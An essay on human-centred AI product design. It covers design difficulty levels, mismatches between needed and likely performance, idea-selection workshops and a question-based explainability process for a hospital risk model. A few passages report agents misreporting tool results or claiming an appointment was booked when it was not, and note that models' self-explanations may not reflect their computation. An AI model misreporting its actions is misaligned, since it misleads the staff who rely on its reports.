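Yang's example of level 4 in 2020 was software that generates natural language, which has since become the most familiar kind of AI. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, by Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), applies the same two sources of difficulty to it. They conclude that capability uncertainty persists, because the people who create these products often expect too much of the models or don't know what they can do. Output complexity has increased, because the output can be any text or image.

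The first of these conclusions covers two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty at the start of a project has shrunk a good deal, because a designer can try out an idea in a chat assistant, as with the to-do list, and the idea works more often as models improve. She is still uncertain whether the people who depend on the result will find it good enough. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) notes that agents have improved rapidly on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. Yet the human maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written code changes that passed such a benchmark. Better models will probably reduce that share, but maintainers have to work with the code afterwards and may care about things that no automatic test checks.

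Language models also fit the four levels less neatly than newsfeeds do. A newsfeed ranker learns continually from its users, whereas a language model may stay the same until its maker replaces it. The replacement can change many abilities at once, and a product team that rents the model may have little say in when this happens. Prompts that the team spent weeks adjusting to the old model may need adjusting again. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) treats this instability as a separate kind of uncertainty, about the system's capabilities, constraints and objectives rather than any single output.

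A language model's level also depends on the product that contains it. If the hospital used one to sort incoming messages into "urgent", "routine" and "wrong department", its designers would have three outputs to design for, much as with the face detector. Putting the same model into a chat window for patients would create something close to a level 4 system.

Agents have made outputs more complex in another way, because their output is a series of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contrasts them with older predictive systems, which gave a person a single output to check, such as a risk score. An agent takes many steps that nobody has programmed or directly supervised. Several models may share the work, with one planning, another carrying out the plan and a third judging the result, and important information can be lost as it passes between them, before anyone sees an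 output. Agents may also invent a software tool that doesn't exist, use a real one with the wrong settings, or misreport what it returned.

If the hospital added an agent to its risk-prediction system, the agent could open the record of a patient with a high risk score, write to her and book a check-up. A nurse would see the message "appointment booked" even if the agent had chosen the wrong clinic or the booking system had refused the request. A well-written explanation under the message wouldn't guarantee that the booking existed. Earlier planning programs also worked through sequences of actions, but *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* points out that their designers had specified the possible situations and actions in advance.

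Better models make long sequences of steps more reliable. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a fifty-step task without error about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 95% of the time. But once agents are that good, people give them longer tasks, and at five hundred steps the success rate is back to about 60%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which improves these odds, but an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. Designers therefore face failures that are rarer but could occur in more places.

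Liang and colleagues studied what designers have to decide for *computer-use agents*, which operate ordinary software by scrolling through pages and pressing buttons. They reviewed eleven such agents, interviewed eight practitioners, and then had 20 people book holiday rentals or shop online through a mock agent that a researcher was secretly operating. Some tasks were ambiguous or risky, or contained errors. The resulting design considerations fall into four main groups: how users make their requests, how the agent explains what it is doing, how users control it, and what they expect of it.

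The study opens with an imaginary designer called Mei, whose agent orders coffee through a shop's website. She can't decide whether it should keep asking the customer questions, report only when it has finished, or do something in between. The designer of a face detector doesn't face this choice, because a detector finishes before anyone could interrupt it. The study maps design decisions without measuring how hard they are, but it supports the view that agents bring new kinds of design work as well as more of the old kind.

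Part of that work is deciding how much complexity to allow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and separately from its capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask the nurse to approve or reject each appointment before booking it. This takes up her time, and if there are enough requests, she may start approving them without reading them.

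UXmatters' *What Puts the Design in AI Behavior* (2026) describes AI products as "unbounded systems", whose range of outcomes designers can neither anticipate nor fully control. This description fits an open-ended chat assistant, and it already fit the search engines that Yang and colleagues placed at level 4. It fits an agent with narrow permissions less well. If the dental clinic let an agent move appointments and do nothing else, the designer still couldn't predict every step the agent would take, but she would know that the worst it could do was move someone to the wrong slot.

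## How can a team tell which AI ideas are worth building?

Limiting the dental clinic's agent to moving appointments is a decision about what to build. Some researchers think AI projects most often go wrong at this stage, before interface design begins. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, report that data scientists tend to think of products customers don't want, while designers tend to think of products nobody can build. Organisations also overlook simple ideas that would be useful straight away.

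Failure rates are the usual evidence for this view, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, cite a study by the research organisation RAND in which more than 80% of AI projects failed, twice the rate for other IT projects, often because teams had picked targets that were too hard. They also mention an estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on the business, though critics dispute the method behind it. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, put the failure rate at 85%, but their source is a 2021 article on the Forbes website. Definitions of "failure" also vary, and some include dropping an idea after a two-week pilot, even though that may have been a sensible decision.

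Jung and colleagues name four reasons AI products fail: the product costs more than it brings in, the model isn't good enough to be useful, nobody needs the product, or it does unacceptable harm. All four can come from the original idea, but a good idea can also fail through poor engineering or bad timing. The figures suggest that AI projects often disappoint, but they don't show how many would have succeeded with a better idea.

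### Ideas that tolerate mistakes

Saxena and colleagues use transcription to show that the same technology can be good enough for one product and inadequate for another. Someone reading a voicemail transcript can still learn who called and why when several words are wrong, but in a court transcript the exact words matter. A designer who knows only that software can turn speech into text will miss this difference.

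Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem by accident in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, while trying to help designers think of AI products that engineers could build. They collected 40 AI features, such as spam filters and crop monitoring, from 14 industries. They chose features that several companies offered, since this suggested the features were feasible and worth paying for. They then used plain verbs to describe what each feature does. To unlock a phone with a face, for example, software has to *detect* a face in an image and *identify* whose it is. Eight verbs covered the whole collection: estimate, forecast, compare, detect, identify, discover, generate and act. In these terms, the hospital's system forecasts emergencies and compares patients by risk.

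Ten students of human-computer interaction thought up features for one familiar service without help, and then for another using slides about AI capabilities. The slides led them to consider more capabilities, but their ideas were still hard to build, mostly because they needed near-perfect performance. The researchers called this a failed pilot. The slides had not covered where AI techniques fail. Knowing this, along with what a technique can do for users, is called *designerly understanding*, and it doesn't require knowing the mathematics.

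For their next attempt, the researchers brought intensive-care clinicians and data scientists together and started from examples in which moderate performance was already useful. These sessions produced many ideas that looked technically safe and of medium to high value to clinicians. The better results may have come from the new examples, from having data scientists there to say what wouldn't work, or from having clinicians who knew the ward. The public *AI Brainstorming Kit* contains the capabilities, the examples and materials for running a workshop.

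### Needed performance and likely performance

Saxena and colleagues wanted to spot harmful ideas before anyone builds them. They define an AI mismatch as a gap between the performance a product's makers can realistically expect and the performance the product needs to be useful and avoid harm.

They gathered 478 reports of harm from incident databases and earlier research, leaving out deliberate misuse, and merged similar ones into 261 cases. They then added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774 cases. Five researchers rated how much expertise and accuracy each case required, wrote possible causes of trouble on sticky notes, and grouped the notes in weekly discussions over a year. They arrived at seven factors and drew each one as a three-by-three grid.

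A team uses three of the grids to make its main judgements. It compares needed with likely performance, expected gaps between groups of people with the importance of avoiding them, and likely performance with the harm an error would do. The other four grids help the team fill these in. To estimate likely performance, the team considers how good its data are and what they leave out. To judge how serious errors would be, it considers whether users expect mistakes and how easily they can find and correct them.

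Performance here means success at the task a person needs done, which can differ greatly from a score on test data. Saxena and colleagues compare unlocking a phone by face to showing ID to a bartender, and surveillance to asking the bartender to find someone among many profile pictures. Lighting and camera angles also vary on the street, so performance will probably be worse there. Police use of facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests.

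The clearest case study compares two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that use public administrative records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment, and a score above a threshold triggers an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. A wrong score could help to separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger, so the tool needs excellent performance, but the records are patchy, often out of date, and affected by caseworkers' biases. The county's other system, Hello Baby, identifies parents of newborns who might want support. Moderate performance is enough for this system because a wrongly chosen family can decline the offer, and a family it misses can still use services that are open to everyone.

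The researchers already knew how the screening tool had turned out when they placed it on the grids, and a mismatch is easy to find in hindsight. They also judge Hello Baby by its design and give no figures on whether families benefited. Still, the comparison is a good argument that changing the decision can lower the accuracy a product needs, even when the data stay much the same.

### The hospital's risk score on the grid

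The hospital has a similar choice. Suppose it has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will have an emergency within a year. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 250 of those 500. If nurses phone everyone it flags, one call in four reaches a patient who will have an emergency, compared with one in twenty if they phoned at random. But if the hospital cancelled follow-up visits for patients with low scores, the other 250 would lose a visit in the year of their emergency. The table compares three uses of the same scores.

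| Use of the score | If the score is too high | If the score is too low | Performance needed | Performance likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning high-risk patients to offer a check-up | The nurse makes an unnecessary call | The patient keeps her ordinary care | Moderate | Moderate |
| Interrupting a doctor with an alert | The doctor loses time and starts to ignore alerts | The doctor may take silence as a sign of safety | Good | Moderate |
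| Cancelling follow-up visits for low-risk patients | The patient keeps a visit she didn't need | The patient loses a visit she needed | Excellent | Moderate |

"Moderate" is a reasonable guess at performance because insurance claims don't record how a patient feels or whether she takes the medicine she collects. Only the phone calls avoid a mismatch. Alerts are risky. Saxena and colleagues report that a sepsis predictor made by the software company Epic failed partly because frequent false alarms wore clinicians out.

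Saxena and colleagues set no numerical threshold between "moderate" and "good", deliberately leaving that judgement to the team, so two teams could put the same idea in different cells. The grid is probably most useful for starting arguments, such as one between a data scientist who thinks one correct call in four is impressive and a nurse who has time for ten calls a week.

Even the phone calls could fail if the hospital chooses patients by score alone, a problem that is easy to miss on the grid. Provost and Ipeirotis distinguish predicting what will happen from predicting what an action will change. A patient may have a high score because she is in the last stage of an illness, and no phone call will keep her out of hospital. Another, with a lower score, may only need someone to notice that she is taking the wrong dose. To learn whom the calls help, the hospital would have to compare similar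 patients who did and didn't get a call.

### Estimates that go out of date

Some of the estimates in *AI Mismatches* are already out of date, much like Holmquist's list of limits. One case study concerns a bot that wrote articles for the technology website Gizmodo and published them without an editor. The articles were often full of factual errors, and those about Star Wars were a typical problem because the films' release order differs from the order of the story. Saxena and colleagues wrote that telling the two orders apart takes a common-sense understanding of time that language models lack, but current models do it easily.

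The performance a task needs changes much more slowly than the performance AI can deliver. A court transcript has to be exact however good speech recognition becomes. A team can therefore keep its judgement of what the task requires and update its estimate of what AI can do by trying a current model on real examples.

How often it should do so depends on what limits performance. If the limit is the model, an estimate may be out of date within months. The hospital's problem is partly that the claims are missing facts, and a better model can't recover an unrecorded fact unless it can be inferred from other data. Saxena and colleagues also call medical diagnosis by language models infeasible because the errors are serious and hard to detect and correct. Greater accuracy weakens that objection by making errors rarer, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

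Their general advice is to look for products that are valuable even with moderate performance. The language-learning company Duolingo did this by having a model draft lesson sentences, of which its teaching experts might keep three in ten. This is a cautious way to start, but as models improve, a team that considers only such ideas will miss more and more products that need excellent performance and could achieve it.

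Better models can also make an idea less valuable. Some professionals in Jung and colleagues' study saw less point in a programming tutor because students could already ask ChatGPT.

### Sorting ideas in a workshop

Jung and colleagues recruited 15 professionals with at least two years' experience of developing AI products. They included designers, data scientists, engineers and business strategists. The participants worked in four teams, playing colleagues at a fictional education company, and sorted six product ideas in a 90-minute online workshop.

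Each idea came on a card that listed what the system would do, what data it would use, who would pay for it, who would use it and who else it would affect. Participants first worked alone, answering 15 questions with "high", "medium" or "low". The topics included value to users, likely bias, how serious errors would be and the cost of running the system. The team then compared answers and agreed where to put the idea on a chart of risk against benefit. The team had ten minutes for every three ideas.

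All four teams rated a system for evaluating teachers and another that watched students for signs of cheating as high risk and low benefit. They generally favoured a career adviser and the programming tutor. They agreed quickly about risks but argued about benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" An automatic essay marker, for instance, would help teachers, but schools would have to pay for it.

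The two worst ideas were relatively easy to agree on. Both involved filming people in classrooms, and the card for the teacher system listed laying off under-performing teachers as one of its purposes. The researchers had chosen the six ideas to cover a wide range of risks and benefits. Real teams more often choose between ideas that all look fairly good, and the ideas may be their own, which makes them harder to reject.

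Participants noticed that the question sheet left out regulation, although they considered privacy law as important as the risks it did cover. When they tried to improve an idea, they almost always changed the business side, such as who would buy it, and overlooked the technology. One suggestion, to have the essay marker show teachers example essays for comparison instead of giving a grade, would also reduce how accurate the tool needed to be.

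Most participants had no part in choosing new products at work. The few who did said board members or investors often overruled them in favour of ambitious, risky ideas. A better method for sorting ideas won't help much if the people using it don't decide what gets built.

Designers working alone also seem to find harm easier to judge than benefit. The 18 designers in a study by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues were better at recognising possible harms than at saying what good a product would do. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit meant to help designers consider both together. It combines the eight capabilities from the *AI Brainstorming Kit* with 24 value cards, of which 14 cover values a product should promote and ten cover protections against harm. Designers can put two cards on the axes of a map and place their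 product ideas between them.

One designer sketched a feature that suggested breaks when it detected that a student was stressed. When the designer put the card for autonomy next to the one for creativity support, they noticed that the feature took a choice away from the student, so they restructured the whole concept.

Thirty designers watched videos about the first version and rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7, but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. Many didn't want to leave their usual software, and many found it arbitrary to score values on a slider. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the toolkit to FigJam, a shared online whiteboard. Twelve designers then tried the new version. Those who saw the harm cards within ten minutes made an average of 3.26 major revisions, compared with 1.84 for the others.

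Designers could use the cards in any order, so those who looked at harms early may already have been more willing to change their minds. The averages of 3.26 and 1.84 revisions can't come from whole-number counts for twelve or fewer people, so the researchers must have counted in some other way. The study also had no comparison group working without the toolkit and no finished products, so it can't show that the revised ideas were better.

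### What happened to the ideas afterwards

Compass, an American estate agency, is a rare case in which we know what later happened to an idea. In 2019 it was considering two AI products that looked equally attractive to its managers. One would show estate agents which of their contacts were likely to sell their homes soon. The other would predict how long a home would take to sell at a given price.

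When Provost and Ipeirotis helped Compass choose which AI ideas to build, they separately rated each product's value if it worked, its likelihood of working, and the investment it required. An idea is more attractive when its value multiplied by its likelihood, divided by the investment, is higher. The likelihood can't be higher than its weakest part allows, whether that is customers' interest, the engineering, the data or the accuracy any model could reach.

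If the first product brought each of about 20,000 estate agents one extra sale a year, at roughly $25,000 in commission, it would earn about $500 million. Past sales provided suitable data for building it. The pricing tool would earn about $90 million at best, and it had the same problem as the hospital's phone calls. To advise a seller, it would have to predict how the same home would have fared at a different price, and past sales don't show that. Compass shelved the pricing tool and built the first product, later reporting annual commission revenue of at least $100 million from homes the product had flagged.

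Provost and Ipeirotis acknowledge that they were among the decision-makers, wrote with hindsight, and have not tested their method independently. One success can't show how often the method works. Because Compass never built the pricing tool, nobody knows whether it would have failed.

Whatever method a team uses to sort ideas, it will see the bad ideas it accepts fail in public, but it won't find out which of the ideas it rejected were good. A company could learn something about the rejected ideas by building small versions of a few that its teams ranked low. Provost and Ipeirotis also recommend small pilots, but for when a team is unsure whether a valuable idea will work, not for checking the ranking.

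## What does a design process built around one AI problem look like?

Suppose the hospital settles on the safest use of its risk score, which is to have nurses phone high-risk patients and offer a check-up. A nurse sees on the list that a patient has a 20% chance of an emergency this year. Before calling, she will want to know why the score is so high and what she could suggest to bring it down. Designing good answers to these questions is the problem of *explainability*, which means giving people the information they need to understand an AI system. Liao and colleagues built a design process around this one problem and tried it on the hospital's system.

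### Selection and translation

By 2021, researchers had published hundreds of algorithms for explaining machine learning models, and companies such as IBM and Microsoft had packaged the popular ones in free toolkits. Liao and colleagues thought this left designers with two problems: *selection*, which means choosing a suitable technique, and *translation*, which means turning its technical output into something users can use. Translation is hard because researchers devised many of these algorithms for engineers checking their own models, and a user such as a nurse lacks an engineer's knowledge and wants explanations for different reasons.

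In practice, teams may skip the step of selecting an explanation technique to suit their users. One data scientist complained that explainable AI was hyped and that everyone talked about just two techniques, LIME and SHAP. Both estimate how much each piece of information about a case contributed to the prediction. A team that uses them by default therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that its users want to know this.

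The researchers set four requirements for their process. It should start from what particular users need in a particular situation, help designers understand the available techniques in a way that is useful for design, and help designers and engineers solve the problem together. It should also cover the whole project, with goals clear enough for the team to judge each new version against them.

They tried to meet all four by organising the work around users' questions. When a nurse asks "Why is this patient at high risk?", a designer can find out what the nurse would do with the answer, and an engineer can look up which algorithms would produce one. The question becomes a *boundary object*, which two professions can each interpret in their own way and use to reach agreement.

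The process has four steps:

1. Designers collect questions from users.
2. They sort the questions, choose priorities and work out what users want the answers for.
3. Designers and engineers match the priority questions to techniques.
4. They design the screens, check them against what users wanted, and revise both the screens and the algorithms.

### A bank of fifty questions

The process uses the *XAI Question Bank* (XAI means explainable AI) to help with sorting and matching. The bank comes from an earlier IBM study, *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which began with a list of questions that existing techniques could answer. The researchers then interviewed 20 design practitioners about what users of their products wanted to know. Of the 170 questions they collected, 124 fitted the list's categories and 22 were too specific to one product. They used the remaining 24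 to add new entries, such as how the system would change over time.

The bank has nine main categories, plus a miscellaneous one. *Data*, *Output* and *Performance* questions are about what the system learned from, what it produces and how well it works, and *How* questions are about its overall logic. The other five categories concern a single prediction, such as that a patient is at high risk. A user might ask why she is at high risk (*Why*), why she is not at low risk (*Why not*) or how the prediction would change if she stopped smoking (*What if*). They might also ask what would have to change for her to count as low risk (*How to be that*) or what could change without altering the prediction (*How to still be this*).

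The practitioners repeatedly ranked Performance at the bottom. They also gave low priority to questions about what would change a prediction, and the interviews produced only three such questions. But the practitioners were speaking on behalf of their users, and the list they discussed started from what algorithms could already do.

### What nine clinicians asked

For step 1, the hospital team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. Five came from the hospital, and the company supplied the other four. The first half of each interview covered the clinicians' work, including how they judged a patient's risk and what they did to prevent unplanned hospital stays. The interviewers then asked how an AI system might help, before asking what the clinicians would want to understand about it. They followed up by asking why a question mattered and what a good answer would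 look like.

The clinicians came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The one who came up with twelve had worked with AI a lot. She wanted to know the patient's main risk factors, what had been done for similar patients who did well, and which medical conditions were common in the training data. She also asked why the engineers had chosen this model, so she would know when to rely on her own experience instead.

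In step 2, the designers translated these questions into the bank's general terms. For example, a doctor who asks which other illnesses make a patient high-risk is asking a Why question. Four categories became priorities.

| Category | What clinicians wanted to know | Clinicians who asked | What the team chose to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | What makes this patient high-risk | 9 of 9 | A chart of the features that raise or lower her score |
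| How to be that | What would reduce her risk | 6 of 9 | Changes that would lower the prediction |
| Data | Whether the training data resemble their own patients | 5 of 9 | The data's source, size, demographics and gaps |
| Performance | For which patients the model works less well | 4 of 9 | How certain the model is about each prediction |

The team set priorities by counting questions. This is simple, but it gives more weight to people who already know about AI, since one clinician supplied 22% of the questions. Counting people instead, as in the table, reduces that problem.

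Six of these nine clinicians asked how to change the outcome, a type of question that hardly came up in the 20 interviews at IBM. The difference may be due to the medical setting, or to asking users instead of their designers. Either way, a team that set its priorities by the earlier ranking would probably have left out the part of the screen that most directly helps a clinician decide what to do.

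The designers separately analysed why clinicians asked their questions, because one question can serve several purposes. They arrived at five user requirements. The system should help clinicians discover things about a patient that aren't obvious, find the most practical next steps, decide whether she needs more of their time, and judge how reliable a particular prediction is. It should also make them more confident about using the system.

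The last of these is an odd goal for an explanation. If the model is poor, a good explanation should make clinicians less confident. A persuasive screen could also meet the requirement without helping anyone. In the 2020 interviews, Liao and colleagues had themselves distinguished between giving users an appropriate level of trust and simply increasing it, and noticed that product teams usually worried about users trusting too little.

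Asking clinicians what they need doesn't always work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the developers of a system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. The developers asked clinicians what explanations would make them trust it, but the clinicians struggled to think about AI in the abstract, and busy ones saw the exercise as an interruption. One alternative was to try the working system in the clinic and note what questions clinicians began to ask.

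The hospital team made the task easier for clinicians by asking what questions they had instead of what explanations they wanted, and by talking about their work first. But people may ask different questions about an imaginary system than about a real score with a patient waiting. For unfamiliar products, Liao and colleagues suggest showing users a scenario or a rough prototype before asking for their questions. If a team can't reach many users, it can use the question bank as a checklist.

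### Feature importance and contrastive explanation

Step 3 uses a mapping guide, a table that lists explanations and algorithms for each category of question, with links to code. The guide's options for Why questions are to show the features that most affected the prediction, a rule that the patient fits, or similar patients with the same result. A *feature* is one piece of information that the model uses, such as age. The team chose to show features because clinicians had asked about risk factors.

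*Feature importance* divides a prediction among the features behind it. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for a patient with no known problems, 11% if she has heart failure, 8% if she smokes, and 20% if both are true. Smoking's share of the extra 15 points depends on the order in which the features are added. It is 3 points if smoking is added first, but 9 if it is added after heart failure. SHAP averages over every possible order, giving 6 points to smoking and 9 to heart failure. LIME instead runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the case and fits a simple formula to its predictions. The hospital team used neither, because it could reuse a previous project's code for another kind of feature importance.

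*Contrastive explanation* describes what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, so it suits the question How to be that. In the same example, removing heart failure would lower the prediction from 20% to 8%, and removing smoking would lower it to 11%. The Why chart attributes 6 points to smoking, but removing it would lower the prediction by 9. Both figures are correct, but a nurse who used the Why chart to estimate the effect of a change would get the wrong number. This is a good reason to find out what she is asking before choosing an algorithm.

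The team chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, an algorithm that finds the features whose change would alter the prediction most and calculates the size of each effect. The team hoped the size of an effect would also help clinicians decide whether a patient needed more of their time, since a small effect might not justify the effort.

The match was looser for Performance. Clinicians had asked about the model's limits, such as which groups of patients it worked less well for. The engineers doubted that a general description of these limits would be useful or hold true widely enough, so the team decided to show the level of certainty for each prediction instead. This helps a clinician judge a single score, but it doesn't show her, for example, that the model is less accurate for patients under forty. Predictions can also be wrong for a whole group even when each one is shown as highly certain.

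### A list of things nobody could change

The first design showed only the contrastive algorithm's output, a list of features that would lower the patient's risk score if changed, with the size of each effect. For the invented patient in the prototype, the list included mood disorders and an emergency department visit from the previous year, which nobody can undo. In the smoking example, the same approach would put heart failure at the top, because removing it lowers the prediction most.

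The team noticed the fault in an internal review, when it compared the design with the requirement about practical next steps. One clinician had said in the interviews that suggestions must be plausible and reasonable in cost, adding, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." Even when a feature could be changed, the list did not show how to change it.

Fixing this required changes to the algorithm as well as the screen. If the designers had only hidden heart failure, the nurse might have seen an empty list, because nothing made the algorithm search for other features. The engineers therefore added constraints that stopped it from suggesting features the team considered unchangeable. Data scientists and designers then listed the features that came up most often and, with help from healthcare experts, linked them to advice wherever they could. "Pneumonia risk" now came with information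 about a vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" came with links to stop-smoking programmes.

Deciding which features are changeable takes medical judgement. A doctor can't delete a mood disorder from a patient's history, but she can often treat it, so a constraint that blocks all medical history could hide something useful.

The repair also didn't fix a more basic problem. A contrastive explanation shows how the model's prediction would change, which may differ from how the patient's risk would change. The model would predict 11% for an otherwise identical patient who didn't smoke, but this patient's risk may not fall to 11% if she quits tomorrow. Years of smoking may have damaged her lungs, and the non-smokers in the training data may have been healthier in ways the claims don't record. The prototype's heading, "risk factors to eliminate", makes it easy to misread the 11% as the risk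 she would have after quitting. Compass shelved its pricing tool because of the same gap between a prediction and the effect of an action.

Later research supports the idea of linking explanations to other resources. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock AI system and asked what they would do with its information. They identified 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action. Participants most often wanted sources they already trusted, such as medical research and practice guidelines, to check the system's output. More than 80% of the actions counted were mental, such as recognising another option or deciding what to expect. A hospital that judged its explanations by how many vaccines nurses ordered would miss most of these actions. But the participants were describing what they would do in an imagined situation,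 which may differ from what they do on a busy ward.

Liao and colleagues tested a later design with the same clinicians but kept the results and the final system confidential. Readers can see why the second list should be better than the first, but not whether the clinicians found it better.

### Other problems, and "design first"

Liao and colleagues want separate processes for fairness, robustness, errors and uncertainty, partly because researchers have produced many algorithms for each problem, and teams have to select among them and make the results understandable. A team concerned with fairness, for instance, has to choose among competing measures and then explain the result to people who may not be comfortable with numbers.

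The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy, since the researchers tried their process only on explainability. Starting from users' questions may work less well for other problems. A clinician knows when she doesn't understand a score, but she is much less likely to know that it is too low for patients who rarely see a doctor, and those patients may not know they have a score. A process for fairness would need to involve people other than the users and examine the data, even if its later steps looked similar.

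In the hospital case, the team had chosen a recurrent neural network before the design process began because it performed better. This type of model is suited to sequences, such as a patient's claims in date order. Because neural networks are opaque, the team could use only *post-hoc* techniques, which explain a finished model from the outside. With a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, engineers could have read many explanations directly from the model.

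Liao and colleagues want teams to work "design first", agreeing on what users should experience before engineers commit to a model. A team could then justify choosing a simpler model, even a less accurate one, because users need a certain explanation. It is impossible to say whether that would have been wise at the hospital, because the details of the model are confidential and the researchers don't report how well a simpler one would have done. The right choice also depends on how the model is used. An offer of a check-up needs only moderate accuracy, so the hospital could give some up for a clear explanation. For an alert that interrupts a doctor, the harm from lower accuracy might outweigh the benefit of the explanation.

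### How well tested is the process?

The researchers developed the process in workshops with 11 practitioners and improved it with comments from another 10, all at the same company. Of the two use cases, only the hospital team had completed all four steps, while the crime analytics team had got halfway. The crime analytics users set up their own models as well as receiving predictions, and they asked things that the question bank didn't cover.

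The hospital team included several explainability researchers, and people who devised the process took part in the work. An ordinary product team would probably find the matching in step 3 harder. Nobody designed the same system with a different process for comparison. The internal review found the unchangeable risk factors, but an hour spent going over a paper sketch with two nurses might have found them too.

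*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) proposes another process for designing explanations, organised around who needs an explanation, what it should contain and how to present it, and illustrates it with an imagined use case. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) proposes MIND-X, a six-step process that takes account of how users already think about a task. For a system that detects fake product reviews, that includes people's rules of thumb for spotting them. This approach could reveal needs that users wouldn't think to express as questions, but it remains unclear which process leads to better explanations.

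Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the question bank more directly in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. They watched 12 art historians use an AI tool to search museum collections for images related to their own research. The art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes each, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. The researchers then matched the historians' comments to the question bank.

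The researchers found the question bank useful but had to add 11 questions. Some were about what a button did or which museum a picture came from, and people often asked who had made the system. The researchers also had trouble telling some existing questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is. Questions about buttons are unlikely to come up in interviews about an imaginary product, so the hospital team could easily have missed some of its users' needs.

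The hospital gathered questions only from doctors and nurses, which makes sense for a screen that only they will see, but patients would have questions too. A patient may well ask the nurse why the hospital is phoning. The University of Vienna's *New Publication! Presenting the XAI Novice Question Bank* announces an extension of the bank for lay people affected by AI in employment and health monitoring. The extension covers areas such as the system's data, context and use.

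### Language models and agents

The question bank was made for systems that give a prediction or recommendation to someone making a decision. Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, tried the method on models that write code. In nine workshops, they showed 43 software professionals examples of generated code and asked what a user would want to know.

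Seven of the 11 categories matched the bank, including Why and Performance. But the most common questions, about 16%, were about what kind of input the model could take and how to phrase it. Such questions hardly matter for the hospital's risk score, because its input is the patient's record. Participants also asked how they could control the model and what its limits were, while Why questions ranked seventh. Collecting questions from users therefore worked for a new kind of AI, but users had different priorities than before.

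The techniques carry over less well than the questions. The hospital's model has a fixed set of features and produces one number, so an algorithm can divide that number among the features. A chat assistant may receive any text and reply with several paragraphs. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a research survey, attributes the extra difficulty to generative AI being open-ended, interactive and context-dependent. It also finds too little work on what different audiences need. Liao, who co-created the question bank, and Vaughan had already called for new approaches to transparency for language models in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023).

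*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that when users ask a chat assistant why it gave an answer, its reply may be fluent without reflecting the computation that produced the answer. If the hospital's language model sorted a message as "routine" and then explained that the patient had mentioned no pain, the nurse couldn't be sure that this had affected the sorting.

One way to check is contrastive explanation, which *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adapts to models that may respond differently to the same prompt. A classifier identifies the characteristic of interest in the output, so engineers can study how changes to the prompt affect it. For the hospital, an engineer could add a mention of pain to the message, run it many times, and count how often the label changed to "urgent". This shows what affects the output without relying on the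 explanation the model generates of its own behavior, but someone has to decide in advance which characteristic matters.

A hospital could also keep its risk model and use a language model only to explain the predictions. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) presents a system that passes the output of standard explanation techniques to a language model, which also draws on a collection of medical knowledge. This could do much of the translation, since the nurse could ask her question in her own words. But a well-written explanation can make a bad prediction convincing. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes an experiment in which a conversational assistant increased users' engagement and trust, but users also trusted the system when its predictions were wrong. That assistant would still have met the hospital team's fifth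 requirement, greater confidence.

Many chatbot users don't seem to want explanations most of the time. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied risks that users reported and found that only 1.23% concerned explainability, which often became important only when the stakes were high and users had to verify an answer. Complaints are a poor measure of need, because people can't complain about an error they haven't noticed. But these complaints do suggest that a product should offer detailed explanations where people have to check something, rather than with every reply.

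With agents, a Why question may be about a whole series of actions. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared feature-based explanations with checks of an agent's *trace*, the record of its actions and their results. Feature importance gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. For agents, it could show which kinds of behaviour tended to go with success across many runs, but it could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

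For the trace checks, a language model marked faults in each record, such as using the wrong tool, without being told whether the agent had succeeded. One fault, losing track of the current state of the task, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This correlation doesn't prove that the fault caused the failures, but it gives engineers something specific to investigate.

A raw trace is too long for most users. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) observes that ChatGPT's agent mode shows so many steps that people may give up reviewing them. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presents a method that first turns the trace into a structured report and then writes an explanation from that report. Human judges rated these explanations more faithful and complete than those from a language model simply asked to explain the trace. For the nurse who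 sees "appointment booked", the most useful explanation may be the booking system's own confirmation, showing the clinic and time, with a link to the other steps in case something looks wrong.

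## How can a design process deal with fairness?

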